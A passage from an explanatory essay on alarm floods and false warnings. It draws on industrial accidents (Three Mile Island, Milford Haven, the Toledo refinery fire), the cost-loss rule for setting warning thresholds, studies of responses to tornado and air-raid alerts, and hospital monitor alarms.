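The operators had learned to discount another warning in the same way. A hot pipe downstream of the relief valve suggests the valve is leaking, and a written procedure required operators to close the backup valve if the pipe's temperature exceeded 130°F. The temperature had been well above that limit for weeks because the relief valve or another valve leaked slightly. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, later found readings of about 198°F in the logs. During the accident the temperature reached 285°F, although Zewe remembered readings of around 230°F. He assumed the pipe was still hot from when the valve had opened normally.

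This made some sense, because operators learn nothing new from a reading being over its limit if it is over every day. But 285°F was almost 90 degrees above the usual reading, and that difference was informative. A higher limit, based on the temperatures the leaking valve normally produced, might have drawn attention to it.

Fixing the leak or following the procedure would have been better still. If staff had closed the backup valve weeks earlier, the reactor would not have drained when the relief valve stuck open. Software that reduced the number of alarms could only have helped the operators find the leak after it started.

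### How much of the accident the alarms explain

Other problems probably mattered more than the alarms. The relief valve's indicator light showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close, not whether it had closed. The plant's owner had installed this light after the valve stuck open a year earlier.

Training had also taught the operators to keep the pressurizer from filling completely, because a full pressurizer makes pressure hard to control, so they cut the emergency water supply when the level rose. The level had risen because pumps were adding water faster than it escaped and because the water was expanding as it heated. About a minute after they cut the supply, steam bubbles began forming in the reactor and pushed more water into the pressurizer, so the level kept rising while the core was losing water. The commission found that leaving the emergency supply running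 would have prevented damage to the core, even with the valve stuck open.

Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose, and they interfered with the emergency water supply. The mistake had no serious consequences because the reactor was running at only 9 percent power and they closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactors, urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none.

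Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the company hadn't told its customers. The operators therefore had little idea how often this happened. Knowing about the nine failures would have given them more reason to doubt the indicator light.

Two crews at different plants misread the same combination of rising level and falling pressure, which suggests that training and instructions were more to blame than either plant's alarm panel. The commission's overview listed poor training, confusing procedures and unheeded lessons before the control room, but it also concluded that a few fairly inexpensive control room improvements would have made the accident significantly easier to manage. The plant's designers, Burns and Roe, had recognized the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it.

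### Milford Haven and Toledo

An explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people on July 24, 1994, about five hours after an electrical storm disturbed the plant. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists several causes, including a valve that was shut when the control system indicated it was open, plant modifications that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The control screens gave no overview of the process, and the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to HSE's full investigation report.

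The alarm record is more detailed for the fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, on September 20, 2022. *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), a report by the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), reconstructs the alarm rate throughout that day.

The trouble began that morning with a leak and an emergency shutdown in one unit. By evening, naphtha, a flammable liquid similar to gasoline, was overfilling a drum. An operator opened a valve to send some of it to another unit, where it filled a tower and overflowed into a second drum, which normally held fuel gas. Two workers, brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, were releasing naphtha from that drum onto the ground when the vapor ignited and killed them.

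| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 7:00 a.m. | The console reaches ten alarms in ten minutes. It drops below that rate in only two ten-minute periods before the fire. |
| 4:56 p.m. | A change in the type of crude oil further upsets the main distillation tower. |
| 5:41 p.m. | An operator opens the valve that sends naphtha to the other unit. From now on there are at least 48 alarms every ten minutes. |
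| 6:10 p.m. | A high-priority alarm signals a high level in the fuel gas drum. |
| 6:17 p.m. | After a second alarm at a higher level, an operator radios the workers outside. |
| 6:30 p.m. | An alarm for high flow into the fuel gas drum sounds 22 times in one minute. |
| 6:46 p.m. | The vapor ignites. |
| 7:04 p.m. | An operator closes the naphtha valve. |

In the 12 hours before the fire, the console received 3,712 alarms, or about one every 12 seconds. The peak was 281 in ten minutes. The drum's first high-level alarm was colored to show its priority, but an operator still took seven minutes to call the workers outside, and the console received 55 alarms in that time.

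The alarm for high flow into the drum was probably the best clue to where the liquid was coming from, because the line normally carried only gas. It was also the most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes, but the CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it.

The CSB concluded that the alarm flood contributed to the deaths by delaying responses to critical alarms. That seems likely, but as at Three Mile Island, it wasn't the only cause. The refinery had never installed a system to close the naphtha valve automatically if the tower got too full, although a hazard study had identified the need for one. Naphtha had also overflowed into the same drum in 2019, and the investigation of that incident led to no lasting measures to prevent another.

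The workers outside responded to the drum's alarms by draining it, which put them in danger. They had no approved procedure for draining it, and the closed drainage system was too small for the overflow. A faster response to the level alarm might only have brought them to the drum sooner. Closing the naphtha valve would have stopped the liquid at its source.

This would have been hard to predict from the refinery's monthly alarm figures. The console was in flood for 0.18 percent of January 2022 and 0.30 percent of February, well within the 1 percent target. On the day before the fire it averaged fewer than ten alarms an hour. On the day of the fire, including the hours afterward, it was in flood for 68.75 percent of the time, or 16.5 hours. In a 30-day month with no other floods, that would give a monthly figure of 2.3 percent, still below the 2.5 percent that counts as poor.

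A monthly average is therefore a bad way to judge how a plant's alarms perform in an emergency. It would be better to review each flood's length, total number of alarms and peak rate. EEMUA has a separate scale for the period after a major upset, which the CSB report quotes. On that scale, 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes is hard to cope with, and more than 100 will very likely lead operators to abandon the alarm system, as Faust wanted to do.

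After the fire, the CSB recommended that ISA add targets for individual alarm floods to its alarm standard. It also asked the refinery's new owner to stop relying on a monthly average. The CSB closed that second recommendation after the owner began measuring floods daily and reviewing every case where a console exceeded a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

### Hiding and grouping alarms

Repeats are the easiest alarms to remove from a flood. Between 5:30 and 6:45 p.m., the Toledo console received 765 alarms from 203 different points, and the six most frequent accounted for 47 percent of them. The CSB concluded that deadbands and delays, which keep one alarm from sounding over and over, would have made the flood more manageable, and that the operators could then have stopped the naphtha.

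They would certainly have helped, but the numbers suggest that they wouldn't have been enough:

| Change | Alarms per ten minutes, on average |
|---|---|
| None | 102 |
| Remove the six most frequent alarms completely | 54 |
| Let each of the 203 points sound only once | 27 |

Even without repeats, alarms would have reached the operators at almost three times the rate that defines a flood. The professional operators in Buddaraju's simulator could handle only about 23 alarms in ten minutes. Removing the most frequent alarms completely would also have removed the high-flow alarm, the one most likely to show operators where the naphtha was coming from. A deadband would have kept that alarm but stopped it from sounding 22 times in a minute.

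To cut a flood of alarms further, a plant has to hide alarms that are true but expected, which is called state-based suppression. A team lists the states that equipment can be in, such as running or shut down, and decides which alarms are not useful in each. The control system works out the current state from its sensors and hides the alarms the team chose for that state. For example, if someone has deliberately shut down a pump, nobody needs an alarm for low flow from it.

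Hiding alarms based on the state of the equipment fails when the control system gets that state wrong. At Three Mile Island, the relief valve's indicator light went off while the valve was stuck open, and designers could easily have used the same signal to tell the software that the valve had closed. At Milford Haven, the control system showed a closed valve as open. Software that relied on either signal could have hidden alarms that someone needed. Checking the state with a second, independent measurement, such as the flow through the valve, is safer.

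Suppression can also fail when a new fault produces the same alarm as a normal event. Zewe expected the discharge pipe to be hot after the relief valve opened, and an engineer writing suppression rules might well have expected the same. A rule that hid the pipe's temperature alarm after every opening would have repeated his mistake. If the rule had expired after 15 minutes, the alarm would have returned while the valve was still leaking, more than two hours before someone closed the backup valve. So each rule should have a time limit or a temperature above which it no longer applies.

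The Toledo refinery's new alarm policy, quoted in the CSB report, allows alarms to be suppressed after an event only if they are irrelevant and hiding them can't create a hazard. This is the right test, but to apply it, a team has to imagine what else could go wrong at the same time.

Another option is to group related alarms. If a compressor has eight temperature sensors, for example, the operator can get a single alarm that the compressor is hot and open a list of the sensors if necessary. But if a second part of the compressor overheats after the group alarm has gone off, the operator may never notice unless the system sounds the alarm again for each new problem.

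Operators can also shelve alarms themselves. As the Toledo tower filled with naphtha, an operator shelved its two high-level alarms. This was understandable, because the operators were deliberately sending naphtha there and already knew the level was high. But shelving the alarms removed the tower from the list of active alarms shortly before the operators needed to work out where the liquid in the fuel gas drum was coming from. A short time limit on shelving reduces this risk. At Toledo, operators could shelve some alarms for up to 12 hours.

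### Showing what came first and what is happening now

If a machine stops and sets off 30 alarms, the earliest one often indicates the cause. A first-out display marks that alarm, so the operator doesn't have to sort through the ones that followed. The printer at Three Mile Island could have shown which alarm came first, but it was running too far behind the alarms.

A first-out display works best when all the alarms follow from one fault. At Three Mile Island, the first event was the loss of the pumps, and the relief valve failed separately 13 seconds later. A display of the first alarm would have directed the operators to the pumps. At Toledo, the flood began more than ten hours before anyone opened the naphtha valve, so the first alarm would have been of little use by evening. The display also needs precise timing. A system that reads each sensor once a second can't determine which of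 two alarms came first if they are a tenth of a second apart.

Operators also need an overview display, which shows a few important measurements together so that they can judge the plant's condition without reading the alarms. The commission noted that the control room at Three Mile Island displayed the temperature and pressure of the reactor's water, but nothing showed directly that the combination meant the water was boiling. Water at 550°F stays liquid at a reactor's normal pressure but boils if the pressure drops below about 1,050 pounds per square inch. A display could have compared the two readings continuously, so that the operators didn't have to think of doing it themselves.

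At Toledo, the equivalent would have been a display of the liquid entering and leaving each vessel, which the operators didn't have. If more enters than leaves, the vessel is filling up, whatever its level gauge shows. The CSB had recommended such a display to BP after a tower overflowed at the company's Texas City refinery in 2005, causing an explosion that killed 15 workers.

An overview display can mislead operators when its measurements are wrong. One naphtha flow meter at Toledo was beyond its range that day and gave misleading readings. Because it was calibrated for a different liquid, one of the fuel gas drum's level gauges stuck at about 67 percent while the drum overflowed. Several instruments at Three Mile Island also went off their scales. An overview display should make it obvious when a reading has reached the end of its range, so that nobody mistakes it for a steady value.

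An overview display can mislead operators if its designers share their misunderstanding. If the display at Three Mile Island had used the pressurizer level to represent the amount of water in the reactor, it would have reinforced the operators' mistaken belief that the reactor had enough water.

### Adding people or shutting down

Extra staff can help with a small flood of alarms, but not with the largest ones. If each operator handled ten alarms, keeping up with Toledo's worst ten minutes would have taken 28 people. They would also have had to coordinate their actions, since opening a valve for one problem can cause another.

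More people, including senior engineers, came to the control room at Three Mile Island as the morning went on. The commission found that significant delays in recognizing the damage continued after supervisors took charge. The supervisors had the same instruments as the operators and many of the same gaps in training.

In an emergency, an extra person may be more useful if they don't answer alarms. One of the operators testified that they closed the backup valve at the suggestion of a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but also because they could think of nothing else to do. His testimony therefore isn't firm evidence that the supervisor's fresh perspective solved the problem. Still, it makes sense to assign one person to step back from the panel and consider what could explain all the readings.

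In many plants the operators can also stop the process. The CSB thought shutting down the Toledo unit, or circulating its contents without new feed, would likely have let staff cope with the alarms. HSE made a similar point about Milford Haven. A plant could set a rule in advance, such as shutting down a unit if more than 50 alarms arrive every ten minutes for half an hour and operators can't explain the cause. Operators then wouldn't have to justify an expensive shutdown during an emergency.

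But a shutdown can be hazardous, and it produces alarms of its own. It also wouldn't have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island, where the reactor shut down within seconds and the danger came from the heat that remained.

### What changed after 1979, and what tests found

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded to the Three Mile Island accident with many requirements. Two, described in its *Task I.D*, concerned the information available to operators. Plant owners had to review their control room designs, including whether the alarm system was useful and whether operators could find important controls and displays. They also had to install a safety parameter display, an overview of the measurements that show whether the reactor is safe.

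Plants also had to display the actual position of relief valves, which would have shown operators that the light was misleading. Each shift had to include a technical advisor with engineering training who could assess an accident while the operators worked the controls.

These changes dealt with several causes at once, so it is hard to tell how much each one improved safety. Simulator experiments can isolate the effect of suppression. Suppression made little difference to the crews at Halden, but they already had well-designed alarms and other displays to consult. It may therefore add less where operators have a good overview, and it could still have helped at Three Mile Island.

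In the earlier experiment, hiding the usual shutdown alarms halved the number of unusual alarms that operators missed. That is closer to what the operators at Three Mile Island needed, because they had to notice an unexpected alarm, for water in the sump, among predictable shutdown alarms.

A plant can run its own test of alarm suppression on a simulator. The Toledo refinery had a simulator for at least one other unit, but not for the tower where the upset occurred. A useful exercise would start with a common breakdown, add a second fault a few seconds later, and make one indicator give a false reading. The trainers could then measure how long crews take to find the second fault with and without suppression, and check whether the software hid any alarm the crews needed.

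## Choosing how many false alarms to accept

After a team has removed the alarms nobody needs, it has to set a threshold for each one that remains. The right threshold depends on how much time and effort a response takes, how much harm it prevents, and whether false alarms make people less likely to respond next time.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that responding to a warning costs C, whether or not the danger is real, and that failing to respond to a real danger costs L. If the probability of the danger is p, ignoring the warning costs pL on average. Responding is worthwhile when pL is greater than C, which means that

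p > C / L

Meteorologists call C/L the cost-loss ratio. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, estimated it for the villagers in Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour of work worth $10, responding to an alarm costs $60. If a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, ignoring a real one costs $600. The ratio is 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent. As many as 90 percent of his warnings could then be false and the villagers would still do better to come every time, but in the fable they stop coming after two or three false alarms.

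L should include only the loss that a response would prevent. If the villagers usually arrive in time to save just one of the three sheep, L drops to $200 and the ratio rises to 0.3. If they always arrive too late to save any, they should not respond, however likely it is that there is a wolf.

The rule also shows how many false alarms to accept when lowering a threshold. With a ratio of 1 to 10, each additional danger caught is worth up to nine additional false alarms. With a ratio of 1 to 100, it is worth up to 99. Suppose ten dangerous events occur in a year, and a detector has two settings:

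| Setting | Events caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 7 | 7 | 50% |
| Sensitive | 9 | 31 | 22.5% |

The sensitive setting catches two more events but gives 24 more false alarms, or 12 for each additional event. That is too many if the ratio is 1 to 10, even though 22.5 percent of the sensitive setting's alarms are true, well above the 10 percent that the rule requires. That percentage is misleading because it includes the seven events that the strict setting also catches. If the ratio is 1 to 100, the sensitive setting is clearly better.

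### When the warner and the listener disagree

The person who issues a warning and the person who hears it may have different cost-loss ratios. If the ratio is 1 to 100 for a weather agency and 1 to 10 for a shopkeeper, the agency is right to warn of a 5 percent danger and the shopkeeper is right to stay open. The agency loses nothing when the shop closes for an afternoon, but it may face an inquiry if someone dies without a warning. The shopkeeper would lose the afternoon's sales by closing, and may have a solid building to shelter in.

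They disagree about every danger with a probability between 1 and 10 percent. If the agency issues the same warning for all dangers above 1 percent, the shopkeeper can't tell which ones to answer and has to judge them by their average. Here is the shopkeeper's best policy for two different mixes of warnings:

| 100 warnings | Average chance of danger | If all warnings sound alike | If each gives its probability |
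|---|---|---|---|
| 80 at 5%, 20 at 50% | 14% | Answer all 100 | Answer the 20 |
| 95 at 5%, 5 at 50% | About 7% | Ignore all 100 | Answer the 5 |

With the second mix, a sensible shopkeeper ignores even the five warnings that have a 50 percent chance of being right. The shopkeeper would do this from the first day, after reading the agency's statistics, though an observer might mistake it for alarm fatigue. Asking people to take warnings more seriously won't help much here. They need more information about each warning, or a cheaper way to respond.

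### When false alarms reduce later responses

The cost-loss rule assumes that people respond to a warning however many false ones came before it. If false alarms make them less willing, a sensitive setting can catch more events and still protect fewer people. Suppose people heed 90 percent of the strict setting's warnings but only 50 percent of the sensitive setting's:

| Setting | Events caught | Share of warnings heeded | Events answered |
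|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 7 | 90% | 6.3 |
| Sensitive | 9 | 50% | 4.5 |
| Sensitive, at break-even | 9 | 70% | 6.3 |

The sensitive setting is better unless its extra false alarms push the response rate below 70 percent. The break-even point depends on the ratio of events the two settings catch. Here the strict setting catches 7 events for every 9 the sensitive one catches, so the response rate can fall by up to 22 percent (from 90 percent to 70) before the sensitive setting becomes the worse choice.

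This comparison leaves out the work of answering false alarms, which favors the strict setting, and the trust people lose when the alarm misses events, which favors the sensitive one.

Roulston and Smith put the same idea into a formula. In their simplest version, the agency warns when the forecast probability exceeds a threshold, t, and the share of people who respond equals t. Forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, and responding costs almost nothing. The loss that warnings prevent is proportional to t(1 − t²), which is greatest when t is 1/√3, or about 58 percent. If false alarms did not make people less likely to respond, the best threshold would be close to zero.

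Roulston and Smith noted that 58 percent is close to the 60 percent threshold Britain's Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather. But the model assumes people are extremely intolerant of false alarms, since only 1 percent of them would respond if the threshold were 1 percent. With a milder assumption and a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, the best threshold was about 30 percent, which cut the average cost by about half compared with a threshold of 1 percent.

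Even the milder assumption is strong, because it implies that raising the threshold from 1 to 30 percent would roughly double the response, from 40 to 79 percent, even though the share of false warnings would drop only from about 50 to 35 percent. When confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms, adjusting the threshold saved less than 5 percent. Roulston and Smith acknowledged that researchers poorly understand how people's responses depend on the threshold. Without evidence of this, the model can't determine where to set the threshold.

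### Tornado warnings

Most of the field evidence comes from American tornado warnings. *False alarms and close calls* (Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues, 2007) reports that 76 percent of the warnings in 2003 were false. The National Weather Service aimed to lower this share, called the false alarm ratio, to 70 percent by 2010.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. After adjusting for other differences, they found 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries when the ratio was one standard deviation higher. The effect appeared whether they calculated the ratio over larger or smaller areas and over longer or shorter periods.

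The study usefully counts deaths and injuries, which are what warnings should prevent, but nobody observed how people responded. In areas where tornadoes are hard to forecast, residents may also find them hard to see coming, which could raise both false alarms and deaths.

Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and the length of advance warning affected casualties by about the same amount. They concluded that the Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms. The service was already near the break-even point described in the example above.

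The deadly 2011 tornado season is weak evidence about false alarms, though the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* presents it as confirmation of that finding. The article mentions that almost 80 percent of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false, but that is barely above the national figure. The tornadoes of April 27, 2011, which killed 252 people in Alabama, were also part of an exceptional outbreak.

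In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by phone about what they had actually done during 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. They finished each set of interviews within a month of the event. About 65 percent of people thought false alarms were rare, rating their frequency as 1 or 2 on a scale of 10. After adjustment for other factors, people's ratings were unrelated to their county's actual false alarm ratio.

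Yet people in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to act. Based on the coefficients Trainor and colleagues reported, a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18 percent lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39 percent lower odds of sheltering compared with doing nothing.

Suppose the association is causal and people either shelter or do nothing. In the example, the strict setting has a false alarm ratio of 50 percent and the sensitive setting has one of 77.5 percent. If 90 percent of people sheltered under the strict setting, about 70 percent would shelter under the sensitive one, which is the break-even point. So an effect as large as the one in this study could cancel the benefit of catching two more events, but only because the sensitive setting produces more than four times as many false alarms.

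The evidence for an effect that large is weak. Only 11 percent of the sampled households responded, and all 804 interviews came from 17 counties, so there were at most 17 false alarm ratios to compare. The events ranged from false alarms to violent tornadoes, including a Bronx tornado that forecasters had missed, so people in some counties may have sheltered more because the storm looked worse. Trainor and colleagues themselves urged significant caution about the result.

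A larger survey contradicted it. For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States online in 2016 and matched their answers to county records. On average, participants estimated that 39 percent of tornado warnings in their area were false, but the actual figure was about 87 percent. About 30 percent of them lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false.

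The actual ratio did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action. When the ratio was ten points higher, the odds of acting were 3 to 6 percent higher, and the margins of error rule out a drop of more than about 6 percent. The survey was therefore precise enough to rule out a drop as large as the 18 percent found in the earlier survey.

People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to report taking action, possibly because people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take more precautions. Of the people who didn't act, 1,341 said they hadn't believed the storm was a threat, but only 459 said they hadn't believed the alert was accurate.

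However, Lim and colleagues relied on people's memories of what they had done, sometimes long after the event, and people may like to remember themselves as careful. After a false alarm, 58 percent expected to be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 55 percent also expected to look for more information before deciding whether to act. That delay could matter when a tornado is minutes away, and researchers won't detect it if they ask only whether people acted.

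Experiments avoid some of these problems by controlling how many false alarms people get. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had people decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads unsalted brought a large penalty if they froze. A computer advised them and gave some groups more false alarms than others.

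In one experiment, slightly lowering the false alarm rate did not significantly affect whether people followed the advice or how good their decisions were. Lim and colleagues cite this as evidence against a false alarm effect, but the experiment did find one when the rates differed more. *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, a press release reprinted by InsuranceNewsNet, quotes the researchers as finding a significant, moderate cry-wolf effect among 354 participants. People made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low.

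Together, the tornado studies don't justify giving up many real warnings to avoid a few false ones. An agency can reasonably start with the threshold from the cost-loss rule, and should raise it only if it has evidence that its own false alarms are reducing response by more than the break-even amount. Lim and colleagues cite a study by Ripberger and colleagues in which missed tornadoes, like false alarms, lowered trust in the Weather Service and people's intention to respond.

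### Hurricanes and the cost of leaving

Trainor and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Dow and Cutter that found no cry-wolf effect for hurricanes. Many people still ignore mandatory evacuation orders. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, cites reports that 40 percent of residents did so before Hurricane Ike in 2008, despite warnings of "certain death", and that about two-thirds did so in some low-lying parts of New York before Hurricane Sandy in 2012.

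The cost-loss rule can explain why people don't act on some warnings even when they aren't fatigued. Sheltering from a tornado usually takes minutes, but evacuating can mean days of lost wages and hotel bills. The same person could have a cost-to-loss ratio of 1 to 1,000 for a tornado and 1 to 20 for a hurricane, and so respond to nearly every tornado warning but refuse to leave for a hurricane. An agency that blamed false alarms for the refusals might raise its warning threshold when it should be making evacuation cheaper, for example by paying for buses.

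### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

The best evidence that responses decline during a real emergency comes from the war in Ukraine. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) used location data from 17 million mobile devices to study more than 3,000 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. It compared people's movements in the ten minutes before each alert with those in the half hour after.

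People moved sharply after an alert, presumably to reach shelter, but this response had weakened considerably by the last three months. The researchers checked whether people had found safer ways to shelter that involved less movement. If people were going to nearby basements, their phones should still have dropped in altitude, but that response had also faded to roughly zero. If people were staying home behind two walls, as the government advised, those away from home should still have moved after an alert, but their response declined almost as much as everyone else's.

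Van Dijcke and colleagues also tested whether people had learned from false alarms to discount alerts. The response declined about as much in areas where recent alerts had less often been false as in areas where they had more often been false. It declined more where people had spent more time under alert in the previous three weeks. The researchers concluded that alert fatigue was the main cause of the decline.

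Another interpretation is that long alerts make responding more burdensome. Someone who has already spent 40 hours in a basement this month may lose a job by spending 40 more, so the cost-loss ratio rises even if the danger stays the same. People may also have grown used to the risk. The phone data don't show which explanation is right, but all of them suggest ending each alert as soon as the danger has passed, which reduces the burden without raising the threshold.

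The researchers estimated that people's responses prevented about 1,300 to 1,600 civilian casualties, or 35 to 45 percent of the number recorded. If people had kept responding as they did at first, they would have avoided 8 to 15 percent of the recorded casualties. Both estimates assume that more movement after an alert reduced casualties, so they are less certain than the decline in movement.

The response to local alerts was about 50 percent stronger on days when the government issued special nationwide warnings about credible threats. Most of these warnings came around public holidays, when people's movements may have been unusual anyway. Specific intelligence is persuasive partly because it is rare, so the effect would probably wear off if the government added a special warning to every alert.

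Telling people how to respond may be more useful than stressing the danger. *Saving Lives During War* (Pompeo, 2025) describes a survey experiment with 2,006 Ukrainians during the 2022 invasion. Participants judged messages much more effective when they included a clear evacuation plan, while changing how the messages framed the danger made little difference. The experiment measured people's opinions of messages, not whether they left. But a plan makes responding easier and more likely to work, so the cost-loss rule predicts that it should help.

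### Phone alerts and sirens

Someone who ignores one warning may still respond to the next, unless they have switched off their phone alerts and never receive it. In the earlier example, suppose the sensitive setting's false alarms led some people to switch off their alerts, while everyone else still heeded 90 percent of them. The sensitive setting would still protect more people until about 22 percent had switched off. The harm is greater if the same switch also silences alerts about other hazards, because someone annoyed by minor flood alerts could miss a wildfire evacuation order.

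Surveys of people who received an alert leave out those who had switched alerts off, but location data can include them. *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts* (2025) uses anonymized network data to study how whole populations respond to evacuation alerts in Chile, where phones have come with the alert system set up by default since 2019. An agency could compare such data with the share of phones that have alerts turned on to learn whether a weak response comes from people ignoring alerts or never seeing them.

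Sirens are harder to switch off, but they give people less information. A siren in Carnation, Washington, gave so many false alarms that one resident told Nautilus, a science magazine, that if it sounded again, "I would have waited to try to figure out whether it was real". One interview can't show how common this reaction is, but it suggests that officials should give people one reliable place to check whether an alarm is real, such as a web page or phone line that is updated as soon as the siren sounds.

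### Stating the probability

Roulston and Smith recommended that forecasters give probabilities and let people apply their own cost-loss ratios. This would solve the shopkeeper's problem. In the road-salting experiment, adding a probability to the forecast improved people's decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice, which a slight reduction in false alarms had failed to do. However, the participants made many similar decisions in a calm setting, whereas someone hearing a tornado warning may have minutes to make just one.

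Some users don't want more numbers. LeClerc quotes an American general who told forecasters, "We need less data and more decision-level information." LeClerc also reviews research suggesting that people sometimes treat probabilities near zero as zero, and that rare events seem less likely to people who have lived through many uneventful warnings than to people who have only read the odds. So it makes sense to combine a probability with advice, such as "There is a 20 percent chance of flooding on your street tonight. Move your car now."

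People may still call such a warning false when nothing happens, as the villagers do in *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a story posted on an online forum. But if the boy's 5 percent estimates are right, the chance that no wolf comes after either of two warnings is 90 percent, and the chance of at least one wolf doesn't pass 50 percent until the 14th warning. Agencies can help people judge whether their estimates are right by publishing their record, for example by showing that floods followed about 20 of the last 100 warnings that gave a 20 percent chance.

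### Warning smaller areas and explaining near misses

The official false alarm ratio treats a tornado warning as correct if a tornado touches down anywhere in the warned area while the warning is in effect, but residents care about whether it will hit their house. Suppose a quarter of warnings are followed by a tornado, the warned area covers 1,000 square kilometers, and a tornado damages 5 of them. The chance that a particular house in the warned area will be damaged is then 1 in 800. If forecasters could shrink the area to 250 square kilometers and still include the tornado just as often, the chance would rise to 1 in 200, and three-quarters of the people who would have received the warning would not be interrupted.

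A smaller warning area may leave out people whom the tornado hits, so how far it can shrink depends on how accurate the forecast is. LeClerc reports that in the mid-1980s, three-day forecasts of where a hurricane would come ashore were off by an average of 350 miles. By about 2012, the average error was 100 miles, which lets officials warn a much shorter stretch of coast. Evacuation orders benefit most from this because each unnecessary one costs so much.

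The Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm whether no tornado forms or one passes just outside the warned area. Barnes and colleagues argued that the usual measures misrepresent both the number of false alarms and forecasters' skill. The public also considers whether a warning was justified. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41 percent described a reasonable warning about something that didn't happen as predicted, while 35 percent described a warning issued without good reason.

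The Weather Service had no regular way to tell people afterward that a warning had been false, or why. A short message could do this, such as "The tornado touched down three miles north of you" or "Radar showed strong rotation, but no tornado formed." *False Alarms and Near Misses* says that openness from agencies can reduce skepticism. The evidence that this changes behavior is weak, since people's definitions of a false alarm didn't predict whether they took shelter. But the messages would cost little to send, and an agency could test them by sending them after some warnings and not others.

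### Graded warnings

A system with several levels can ask for a cheap response when the danger is unlikely and an expensive one when it is likely. Suppose evacuating costs a family $1,000 and would prevent a loss of $10,000, so it is worthwhile above 10 percent. The family could also spend $100 moving valuables upstairs, which would prevent half the loss. These are the average net benefits of each response:

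| Chance of flood | Move valuables | Evacuate | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$50 | −$900 | Do nothing |
| 5% | $150 | −$500 | Move valuables |
| 15% | $650 | $500 | Move valuables |
| 30% | $1,400 | $2,000 | Evacuate |

Moving valuables is the best choice when the chance of a flood is between 2 and 18 percent. At 5 percent, the agency can therefore issue a warning that asks the family to move valuables, rather than to evacuate, which they would be right to refuse. Having this option also raises the threshold for evacuation from 10 to 18 percent, because evacuating now has to be better than moving valuables, not just better than doing nothing. These thresholds apply only to property losses. If the flood could kill someone, moving valuables would not prevent that loss, and the threshold for evacuation should be much lower.

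Each warning level needs its own response, as alarm priorities do in a plant. The lower level will produce most of the false alarms, so its alerts should arrive quietly, perhaps as silent notifications, and the siren should be reserved for evacuation. If agencies use the same loud tone for both levels, people may switch off the alerts because of the lower level and then miss a higher-level warning.

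## Changing hospital alarms and testing whether patients are safer

A hospital ward can reduce useless alarms in many ways, from changing electrodes more often to buying equipment with new sounds. Few researchers have checked whether nurses then respond better to the remaining alarms, or whether fewer patients come to harm.

### Replacing electrodes

Electrodes are the sticky pads that pick up the heart's electrical signal. As their gel dries out, the signal gets noisier, and the noise may set off a false alarm for an abnormal rhythm. Cleaning the skin and changing the pads every day should prevent some of these alarms.

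Cvach and colleagues (2013), in *Daily Electrode Change and Effect on Cardiac Monitor Alarms*, reported 46 percent fewer alarms per bed on two units after nurses began changing electrodes daily. They compared eight days before daily changes began with eight days after, and had no comparison unit.

*Effect of Nursing Interventions on Physiologic Monitor Alarm Rates* (Mammone, 2014) did have a comparison group. In one of two neuroscience intensive care units, nurses prepared patients' skin and applied high-quality electrodes every day. This did not reduce technical alarms, alarms for dangerous rhythms, or the share of those rhythm alarms that were false. Alarms for failed electrode connections rose in both units. Without the second unit, it would have been easy to blame the new routine for the increase. The test was small, with only one unit per group, but its results make the 46 percent figure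 less convincing.

Daily changes cost little and add little risk, although they can irritate fragile skin and they interrupt monitoring for a moment.

### Fitting limits to the patient

Monitors start with default limits that suit some patients badly. Nurses can prevent many needless alarms by setting limits around the patient's usual readings. Nobody did this for the San Francisco patient whose heart rate hovered just above the limit.

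*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviews nine studies of alarm management in intensive care. In one, by Clemenson and Tellson, setting alarm limits for heart and breathing rate about 15 percent above and below the patient's values cut alarms that required no action by up to 43 percent. In another, the total number of alarms rose after nurses adjusted the limits to each patient.

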